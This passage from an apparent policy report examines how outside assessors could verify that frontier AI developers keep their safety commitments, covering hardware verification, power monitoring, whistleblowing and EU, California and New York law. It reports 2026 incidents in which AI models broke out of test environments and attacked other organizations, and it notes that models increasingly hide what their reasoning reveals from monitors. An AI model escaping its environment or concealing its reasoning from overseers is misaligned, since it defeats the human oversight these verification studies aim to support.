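Coverage is poorest when a step takes place outside the systems the assessor can see. Suppose a few employees download an open model and train it on rented chips, without copying Model A, using the developer's cluster or needing a manager's approval. Checks on the developer's own systems would miss all of this, except perhaps a payment to a cloud company. By the weakest-part reasoning, a determined violator would prefer this route if the best open model were good enough for its purpose. An assessor should therefore worry less about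 this route the further open models trail the developer's own.

### Where the developer ends

A developer's boundaries are much less clear than those of a state, which has a border and one government that signs the safeguards agreement for all the peaceful nuclear activities inside it. For example, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with European Union rules and OpenAI OpCo LLC for complying with California's. An assessor whose mandate named only one of these companies might have no right to examine work at the other.

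Several of the 2026 cases crossed these edges. Anthropic's models reached the internet from an environment that its contractor Irregular had built, and Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic through another company's software. Anthropic concluded that its contractors' test environments need the same monitoring and protection as its own. An audit limited to Anthropic's own staff and servers could have missed both the open internet connection and the weak point in the other company's software.

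An assessor would want help from cloud companies, which may hold the developer's weights and usually keep the best records of its chip use. But these companies also serve thousands of other customers who have not agreed to verification. An assessor could reasonably ask for records of accounts held by the developer and its affiliates. To look for accounts the developer uses under other names, the assessor would have to search those customers' data, which is the kind of intrusion that Baker and colleagues wanted verification to avoid.

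Former employees are even harder to place in the analysis. A researcher who moves to a rival brings knowledge of how to train a model, usually legally, and that knowledge shortens the routes open to the new employer. In a severe case from the nuclear field, A. Q. Khan's stolen centrifuge designs made enrichment easier for several countries. An assessor cannot keep former employees under observation, and should not try to, but can treat what they know as an asset of the company they join and confirm that their access to weights and systems ended when they left.

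An assessor could draw the boundary by function instead of ownership. The assessment would cover any person or company that can hold a copy of the developer's weights, train a model on its behalf or connect its models to outside systems. For the invented developer, this would include the affiliate, the testing contractor, any partner that holds the weights, and the part of the cloud company that runs the developer's jobs. It would leave out ordinary customers and office furniture suppliers. The rule would still miss a founder's separate company with no formal link to the developer, unless the assessor also asked who paid for the chips.

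### How quickly the map changes

The nuclear fuel cycle changes slowly, so the IAEA can keep its catalogue of processes for many years and revise the details. A map of the routes at an AI developer goes out of date faster, because known routes get shorter and developers keep giving models new kinds of work.

The IAEA's five-year limit would be too long for AI developers. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> in five years. A thousand chips could then do in less than four hours what would take the invented developer's whole cluster months today. The trend may not last that long, but with a five-year limit, an assessor would have to list almost every route for almost every company with a rented cluster. A one-year limit would be more useful, though the assessor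 would have to repeat the analysis well before the year ended.

Models are also quickly getting better at using tools. IFP reports that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles roughly every seven months, or slightly more than triples each year. An assessor who decided in January that Model A could not carry out a month-long cyberattack might have to reconsider by summer, even if the developer's declared plans had not changed. Automated AI research could speed up this growth, although IFP notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in general capability as of August 2026.

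The cases also show how a known route can move up the ranking. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve company policies, only four listed loss of control, misalignment or autonomous replication as threats. OpenAI's listed threats were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Seven months later, its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another organization. Specialists had foreseen this kind of route, but most companies had given other routes more attention.

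New variants can appear even while a company is closing off old ones. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published about a month after the September incident, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own barriers. The models found new ways to reach the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. An assessor who had listed only the September gap would have been checking for a problem OpenAI already knew about.

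The broad steps may be more stable than the variants. The 2026 incidents all involved someone connecting a model to tools or networks, or an outsider getting into company systems, and the map includes both. This is only weak support, because the map was made after the incidents and would be expected to fit them. A fairer test would be to keep the map unchanged and count how many incidents over the next year fall outside it.

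Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose extra reviews after major changes such as a new release or a serious incident. The assessor could also revise the map after these events. The assessor would keep the shared steps fixed for longer, so the developer knew what to expect, and would revise the times and priorities whenever the developer trained a stronger model or gave an existing one a new kind of access.

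## The evidence that could reveal each step

After listing the routes, an assessor looks for evidence that someone is taking one. Some evidence can confirm what the developer declared, and other evidence can help find what it left out. For example, repeating parts of Model A's training could confirm its declared compute but would not reveal the biological version.

### Six layers of verification

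Baker and colleagues sorted the main methods for checking large-scale computing into six layers. Each layer groups similar methods that together cover all four of their verification tasks, two for declared computing and two for undeclared computing. A complete version of any one layer could therefore verify compliance by itself, with the others as backup.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 | Main open problems |
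|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Functions built into AI chips keep traces of what the chips do, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common but probably not secure enough | Identify disguised models and data; confirm that a finished chip matches its design; get stronger security into leading chips |
| Off-chip network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips, to compare with declared work | Would fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Show from the traffic that only declared work ran; design and make the taps; build small clusters that both sides can secure |
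| Off-chip analog sensors | Secured chips repeat parts of the declared work, and sensors such as power meters check that the total adds up | Would fit existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved | Detect code and data that fake a repeat; predict the power a job should use; make sensors and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff have private channels and incentives to report violations | Ready to set up | Effect depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
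| Interviews of personnel | Staff reveal violations, for example by contradicting one another | Simple, with precedents | Effect depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence activities | Agencies gather human, cyber and signals intelligence | Long established, and a state may be able to act alone | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. Only governments have access to national intelligence, so a private auditor would have at most five layers.

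On-chip features would give the clearest view of what a chip has done. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, and that software could sign a record of how the chip produced each model. But researchers working alone on small budgets have broken similar features in leading companies' products, and engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million flawed H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

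### Confirming declared work

To check a declared training run, an assessor can repeat randomly chosen parts of it on separate chips. The developer supplies the code, the data and intermediate copies of the model, and the assessor checks whether the results roughly match. Any mismatch needs explaining, while a match is good but not conclusive evidence, because a developer might fake results it never computed. Researchers are still working on tests that would expose such fakes.

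Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between confirming that chips run only permitted models and confirming that training stays within agreed limits. The first check could support a complete pause in training. The second is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue, which a developer under ordinary safety commitments will want.

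*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a way to check declared work using a data centre's communications. Network taps on every wire to the outside world calculate hashes, or short fingerprints, of everything that passes. The assessor receives only the hashes, and the developer must keep the data. Later, the assessor picks hashes at random, and the developer must produce the matching data in a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work.

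If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random challenges find at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

With 3,200 challenges, the assessor has a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreports one record in a thousand. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3%.

The taps would make it hard for a developer to send the results of undeclared work out over the wires without leaving a trace, but they would not stop the work itself. Someone could still carry Model A out of the building on a two-terabyte drive, so the design also depends on physical monitoring. The design does not cover data centres that the assessor does not know about.

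Cost is not the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside links would have an upfront cost of less than 0.01% of the cost of the site, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps inside the data centre, where chips exchange far more data, would be harder to install.

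An assessor can also test a declared model through the developer's public service. But Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might recognize the tester from the questions or the internet address and substitute a safer model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that could prevent this. A developer commits to one model in advance, then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. The proofs would show which model answered, but not how the developer trained it or what other models the developer has.

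### Answering yes or no without exposing the model

Developers will resist any check that exposes their weights. One solution is to do the check on a sealed computer that releases only the answer. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether Model A gives dangerous help on more than an agreed share of biology questions:

1. When training ends, the developer sends the assessor a hash of the weights.
2. The developer loads the weights into the sealed computer and the assessor loads the questions. Neither side can see what the other has loaded.
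3. The computer confirms that the weights match the hash, runs the test and releases a single "yes" or "no".

The hash prevents the developer from substituting another model, and the secrecy of the questions prevents it from training Model A to pass.

A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information. Model A's file has 8 trillion bits, so even a thousand answers would reveal almost nothing about the weights. But a single answer can reveal a trade secret, such as whether the developer uses a certain training method. The two sides would have to agree on the permitted questions beforehand.

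According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has already piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. The pilot used Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets several parties share encrypted data with one approved program. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. That weakness may be acceptable between a company and an auditor it has hired, but probably not between rival states.

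The main unsolved problem is how both sides can trust the sealed computer. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a complete system, cites a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic device has no hidden weaknesses. In the draft's design, each side checks the same results on its own processors, and the two sides jointly inspect only simple optical parts that contain no logic.

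False alarms are another difficulty. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flips one bit in memory. The agreement will soon collapse if assessors treat every mismatch as a violation, but excusing them all would let a cheat blame the equipment. Someone could also trigger faults deliberately to leak information one bit at a time. The draft therefore proposes that the two sides agree on a normal rate of faults and investigate any higher rate.

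An assessor can use sealed computers only to answer questions about files. To find out why managers shortened a safety test, the assessor has to read their messages or speak to them, and will learn about other company business along the way. For technical checks that need follow-up questions, Baker and colleagues suggest using AI agents, because operators could wipe the agents' memories afterwards. The same approach might work for company messages if the agents became reliable enough.

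### Finding undeclared work on known chips

An assessor can look for hidden work by measuring a data centre's electricity use. The developer controls the software on its chips, but it would find it much harder to falsify a meter that the assessor owns and guards. Over a given period, the energy used is

E = r<sub>d</sub>C<sub>d</sub> + r<sub>h</sub>C<sub>h</sub> + E<sub>0</sub>,

where C<sub>d</sub> and C<sub>h</sub> are the declared and hidden operations, r<sub>d</sub> and r<sub>h</sub> are the energy each kind of operation takes, and E<sub>0</sub> is overhead such as cooling. The meter measures only E. By running the declared work unusually efficiently, a developer can free energy for hidden work without raising the total above a plausible level.

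*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much computing a developer could hide this way on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. With the strictest extra conditions, including a right to repeat the declared work at the same settings, the upper limit fell to 5.9%. At the invented developer, 5.9% of the cluster's capacity over 100 days would still be about 17 times the computing in the biological run.

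The pattern of power use may reveal more than the total. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations many times, which gives the power use a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings for a whole data centre. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. An operator who varied the work in each cycle as much as possible could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, varying the work this way also required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

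Sensors on individual chips may be more precise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current during normal declared work. A program flagged anything that did not resemble the recording. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

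The method needs a recording that includes every kind of declared work and no secret training. If inspectors leave out a kind of declared work, the monitor raises constant alarms, which alert them to the problem. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may classify later training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson used a small model on a single chip, and the operator in the experiment did not adjust its disguises to evade the monitor. The results are promising for finding small jobs, but a data centre with 10,000 different chips and hundreds of changing jobs would be a much harder test.

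The developer's own records could reveal hidden work without new hardware. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, including who started it, what data it used and which AI agents it launched. Each company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. In the invented case, the log would show who trained the biological version if the team used the developer's cluster and nobody removed the entry.

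Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They project that further audit measures could reduce the error in measuring how a company divides its computing between broad purposes to about 6%. The remaining risks they list include computing outside the company, research under a misleading label, dishonest executives and conspiracies that executives do not know about.

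### Finding chips that nobody declared

Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and look for hidden rooms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Remote visits are cheaper. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs in which an auditor tells the person with the camera where to go, and rates them as relatively established but relatively invasive. For either kind of visit to help, the inspector must know which building to look at.

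Tracking chips from the factory could lead inspectors to the right building, but governments lose track of many chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 85 times the number in the $160 million smuggling case described earlier.

Nvidia has a tool that can check where its chips are and plans to use it with some cloud companies outside the United States. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia has given no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is often accurate enough to show that a chip is in the wrong country, but not whether it is in a developer's declared data centre or an undeclared one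 across town.

Satellite images, including infrared ones, can help find large data centres. Purchases of cooling equipment, power contracts and financial accounts can show that a company is paying for more computing than it has declared. Baker and colleagues treat all of these as supplements because a determined developer could evade them. Evading them may leave other traces, however. For example, a company that built a data centre under water to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few firms with the right experience, and someone there might reveal the project.

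Outside information is much better at showing that a data centre exists than at showing how it is used. A satellite image cannot show whether the chips inside are running models for customers or training a model. Rented chips are also hard to find this way, because they may be in a well-known building that serves thousands of other customers.

### What staff know

Employees can report things that leave no trace in a chip or a power meter, such as an instruction to keep a project off the record. Many people may know about a large project. Developers credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues.

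An illustration shows why numbers matter. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 287 people does so is

1 − 0.99<sup>287</sup> ≈ 94%.

With five people, it is about 5%. The first figure is probably too high, because employees do not decide independently: they have the same managers, own shares in the same company and fear losing their jobs. The 5% figure is why Baker and colleagues do not expect whistleblowing or interviews to be reliable for small projects, and a team of five could train the biological version of Model A.

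Staff also have to recognize a violation when they see one. An engineer may see a training run without realizing that the company never declared it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read some of their employer's declarations in confidence. They also propose anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings with the assessor. If everyone attends, a manager cannot identify a whistleblower by checking who went.

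Interviews can help even if nobody wants to report anything. An assessor can ask several people separately about the same training run and compare their answers, though the answers may also match because people prepared a story together. An agreed list of topics would limit how much confidential information comes out. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

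Companies could set up both programmes within months, but both may become less useful as AI systems do more of the engineering, because fewer people will know what a developer is training. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them, although someone could remove that training.

### Model tests, monitoring and security tests

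Independent testing of models is already common. It can prove that a model has an ability but cannot rule one out, and it covers only the models that the developer hands over.

Monitoring is the main source of evidence about what models do inside a company, and other methods cannot yet fully replace it. Automated systems, often other AI models, read a model's actions and written reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Monitoring can be fast, as it was in OpenAI's September incident, but it depends on what the model writes down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning reveals.

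An assessor can therefore use monitoring records to show that an incident happened, but not that none did. The records are more convincing if the assessor has tested the monitor, for example by planting harmless imitations of bad behaviour and counting how many it flags. But a model that hides its aims could still go undetected if its bad behaviour is harder to spot than the imitations.

Security assessments have a similar limit. The assessor hires specialists to try to break in, or checks who can reach the weights and whether a test environment is cut off from the internet. A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, as it did when Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's business systems. A failed attempt may mean only that the specialists were less skilled or less patient than a foreign intelligence agency. These assessments are available now, and they could have found the open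 connection in an Anthropic contractor's environment before a model used it. They can show that a theft is possible, but not whether one has happened.

### Prototypes of 2026

Interest in technical verification grew after July 2026, when leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) cited experts who said the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown. More than 100 researchers and engineers had already attended a workshop in May on how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

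Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two companies' pilots on real hardware. Amodo's own trial system uses network taps and repeats declared work on a rack of H200 chips. At a test site run by Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on racks of H100 servers. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results should be more informative than a developer's demonstration of its own product.

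None of this was ready for general use by December. David (in Somerville), a non-specialist who surveyed the field, wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

The Oxford-led study by Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them in 2025 and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort.

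| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "yes" rating for data centres depends on new verification hardware at each site and on a shared data centre that both sides trust to run confidential calculations. Harack and colleagues gave this rating under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could split a large training run among many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, closing the technical gap would mostly take money and time. But their rating applies to rules on computing, and a whole-organization assessor would also need evidence about partners, contractors and staff.

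### Which routes have two kinds of evidence

The illustrative table below matches each class of route with the evidence for it. Two kinds of evidence count as independent if a developer who defeated one would still have to deal with the other. The table assumes that the developer has agreed to give the assessor access.

| Class of route | Evidence usable now | Evidence in development | Independent kinds now |
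|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run on known chips | Job records; staff | Sensors; network taps; repeats of declared work | Two |
| Small training run on known chips | Job records | Sensors on each chip; network taps | One |
| Large training run on undeclared chips | Staff; purchases, payments and satellite images | Chip tracking | Two, both uncertain |
| Small training run on undeclared chips | Nothing dependable | Nothing dependable | None |
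| Release to the public or partners | Tests of the released version; records of permissions | Proof of which model answered | Two |
| Internal deployment | Records of permissions and use; staff | Network taps | Two |
| Theft or leak of weights | Records of access | Network taps on outgoing data | One |
| Model acting outside its environment | Security tests of the barriers; monitoring records | Network taps | Two |

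The row with no dependable evidence includes employees who download an open model and train it on rented chips. Most technical research focuses on clusters of thousands of chips, so it will not help with this case. If the employees start from Model A instead, access records could reveal that they copied it.

The developer's own records appear in six of the eight rows, under different names. If a few administrators can alter all of these records, all six rows lose that evidence at once. Thefts and small training runs on known chips would then have no evidence left, and the other four rows would have one kind each. Network taps and sensors would help because the developer's administrators do not control them.

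As a cheaper precaution, the developer could now start sending the assessor a daily hash of its records, so that nobody could rewrite them later without causing a mismatch. This would not reveal a job that someone kept out of the records from the start. To find such a job, the assessor would need one of the unfinished technical tools or an employee willing to report it.

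## What current laws and company rules examine

An assessor can collect this evidence only if a law, a contract or the developer's own promise gives them access to it. As of December 2026, the main obligations on frontier developers come from the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027) and companies' own safety policies. These differ in what makes a developer subject to them, which of the twelve routes they cover and who checks compliance.

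The California figures below come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted law. The New York figures come from the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which replaced the RAISE Act's original text.

| Law | Training compute that triggers it | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
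| SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |

All three laws start with a model rather than a data centre. The United States briefly had a rule that started with data centres. In 2024, according to Belfield, American companies had to tell the government about large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers, so that nobody could carry out a big training run unnoticed. Belfield hoped this would develop into regular usage reports and then inspections, but President Trump later revoked the executive order that imposed the duty.

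### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", a class based on the abilities of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says the European Commission can amend this threshold as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. California's law requires only a yearly reassessment of its threshold.

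Model A, at 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would be well above the European threshold. Its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. It would also have to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

Companies can show they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, which many frontier developers have signed. The Code covers more of the organization than the Act's trigger suggests. For each risk, signatories must define measurable levels of danger based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days.

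*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Code also makes the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that the company manages these risks adequately. The company chooses who provides that assurance and can choose its own staff.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that European regulators receive the companies' reports directly, while California's law relies more on publication. The European Commission can also demand documents and conduct its own evaluation of a model, with access to source code if necessary. No American law gives officials a comparable power. But this power applies to a particular general-purpose model, so officials who suspected that Model A had an undeclared biological version would not have a general right to search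 the developer's clusters for it.

The Act is also weaker before a model reaches the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point, although a provider of a covered model must consider risks that arise during development. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before the Act clearly applied to it.

### California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the important duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

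The law would not cover the invented developer at all if Model A were its largest model. The biological training adds 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to Model A's 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The team could repeat a run of that size on the same model every week for more than a year before the total passed 10<sup>26</sup>.

By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below California's threshold for frontier models. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but many of its duties concern frontier models specifically.

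A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company:

- decides whether a model has dangerous abilities;
- protects unreleased weights;
- manages the risks of its own internal use;
- uses outside assessors;
- makes sure that its staff carry out these procedures.

The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, along with the reasons for it, within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The company's own framework sets out how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

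Internal deployment receives more attention in California than in Europe. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes. This improves on reports that begin with a public release. However, the summaries cover only the assessments that the company chose to make, so they would omit a model that its safety team never assessed.

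The definition of a reportable incident leaves a larger gap. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights or a loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury. If spies copied the weights but had not yet used them, this law would not require the company to tell the state. By the time someone had been hurt, the thieves could have made any number of copies.

Two other kinds of incident are reportable. One is catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

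The incidents that Anthropic found in July 2026 seem to fit none of these descriptions, because Anthropic reported no injuries, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the models had not tried to hide what they did. An assessor relying on mandatory reports might never have learned of the incidents.

The whistleblower rules for frontier developers protect only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer can't punish these employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer who came across an unlogged training run would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

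The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks the rules. The law does not provide for inspections or require an outside audit. A company has to describe how far outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments, but it could truthfully answer that they were not involved.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's law. The two laws share a compute threshold, a revenue test and almost the same definition of an incident, so although New York's reporting deadline is shorter, developers still do not have to report a theft of model weights that has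 not yet hurt anyone.

The main difference is that New York is creating a dedicated regulatory office within its Department of Financial Services. The large developers will pay the office's running costs. They must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it at least every two years. The statement gives the company's trading names, its New York offices and its main owners.

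Those details would help an assessor establish which entities belong to a developer, since they could reveal an affiliate operating under another name. But they cover much less than a nuclear declaration, because the statute does not require a developer to list its clusters, training runs or unreleased models.

New York could go further without a new law, because the new office decides what else the statement must contain and can write rules requiring more reporting. The office can also refuse a developer's proposal to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months, which California's agency has no stated power to do. It is unknown whether the office will use these powers, as it does not start enforcing the Act until 2027.

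The amendments also removed a useful provision, in an earlier version from the New York State Senate, that covered models distilled from a frontier model. Under the final text, a distilled model counts only if its own training passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but distillation is attractive largely because it needs far fewer.

In both states, a company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write cautious or vague frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026) would address this by having the new office set minimum standards for them. The bill was introduced in May and went to committee.

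### Washington and London

Congress has debated several national rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, and a developer's duties would depend on its size. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

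But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. A national law could also weaken existing rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would block for three years any state laws aimed specifically at AI model development.

An article in Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization, a body that would write and enforce binding rules for its members under a government supervisor. Every frontier developer would have to obey its rules. The body would regulate companies rather than models, but the proposals so far give little detail about how it would work.

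The United States appears to have no general federal law on frontier developers in force in December 2026, and Britain has no dedicated law either. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models with developers' cooperation, so a company can decide what to hand over.

### What companies promise

Company policies usually promise stronger security, more safeguards or a pause if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. METR's latest comparison, from December 2025, shows how many of the twelve published policies include each kind of promise.

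| Promise | Number of policies |
|---|---|
| Safeguards when a model is deployed | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external accountability | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Conditions for stopping a deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The last row weakens the others because a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a company that tests half-heartedly may never trigger its own promises. The table also shows only whether a policy contains a promise, not whether the company has kept it.

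The policies of the three best-known developers in the comparison differ in what they cover. OpenAI's policy has two levels. It requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level, and during development for a model at the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google DeepMind's policy covers misuse by people and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the version METR examined, concentrated on weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research.

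Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved towards looking at the company as a whole. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, added regular risk reports that cover its models together instead of one release at a time. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review comes at the point where several 2026 incidents began, when staff gave a model real work inside the company.

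This kind of review depends on staff bringing the model to the reviewers. The team that trained a copy of Model A considered its work an experiment, so it might never have asked for a review. A risk report on all of a company's models can also cover only the models its writers know about.

Companies also pay outsiders to check some of their work. Gomez and colleagues found that outsiders mostly test the abilities and safeguards of particular models, or certify parts of a company's security. They found little evidence that outsiders checked governance across a whole company, or whether it followed its own safety policy. Outsiders also did little to examine how companies used models internally before release.

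### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's Carnegie proposal to regulate companies, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), offers a sample trigger under which the rules would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

They also argue that training compute is hard to define, which is a separate problem from the falling amount of compute that a given ability requires. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier copy, a regulator has to decide whether the repeated work counts. The same problem arises with computing used to generate training data, and with a model that continues to learn after release. If two states decided differently, the same model could be covered in one but not the other. Companies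 close to the threshold would prefer whichever answer kept them below it, and regulators might have to audit a company's training to find out whether the law applied.

A trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid these questions, but it would give companies a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding them would bring the company under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks.

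Their main argument for whole-organization verification is that some risks do not come from any single model. For example, a developer might have a very capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does know about them. Each could pass its own safety test, but the two might be dangerous together. A spy could also steal a valuable training method, or managers could quietly abolish a safety committee, without changing any model.

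Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks. Many financial rules apply to the whole institution because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, since a manufacturer can do little to make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. AI developers are more like banks because they keep changing, connecting and reusing their models after the first tests.

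The approach would also remove the need to define a "new" model. A covered company would regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models and systems it was training, storing or deploying. It would also report before any decision likely to greatly increase ability or risk. The rule would cover the biological version of Model A if the company knew about it, whether or not lawyers considered it a separate model.

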